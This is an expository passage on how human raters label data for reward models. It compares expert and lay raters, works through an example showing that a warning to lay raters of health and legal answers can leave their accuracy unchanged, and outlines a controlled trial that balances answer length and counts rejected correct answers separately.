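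*Expert raters* did better than crowd workers in Wu and Aji's comparison, though the researchers chose them for their command of English rather than their knowledge of the questions' subjects. Experts are expensive, so a developer with a limited budget might save them for prompts that other raters can't judge. HelpSteer2 dropped such prompts, which keeps bad labels out of the data but leaves the reward model without human guidance on those subjects.

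### Warnings for lay raters of health and legal advice

Raters without medical or legal training usually have no reference answer and can't judge which source to trust. A warning such as "a long, confident answer may still be wrong" is easy to add to a rating form, but it may only make raters more sceptical of every answer.

Suppose lay raters approve 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 points, to 60% and 50%. If half of the answers are right, the raters judge 55% of all answers correctly both before and after the warning, even though the drop in approved wrong answers looks like a success.

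A trial therefore has to measure how raters treat right answers as well as wrong ones. It would use answers that doctors or lawyers had checked, and randomly assign lay raters to see them alone, with a warning, or with a short expert reference. The right answer should be longer in some pairs and shorter in others. Otherwise, raters who respond to the warning by always choosing the shorter answer would seem to have become more accurate.

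The results should also count rejections of correct answers separately from approvals of wrong ones, because the harm each does varies from question to question. For example, a rater who has learned to distrust confident answers might reject one that correctly says chest pain needs urgent care, which could do as much harm as approving false reassurance.
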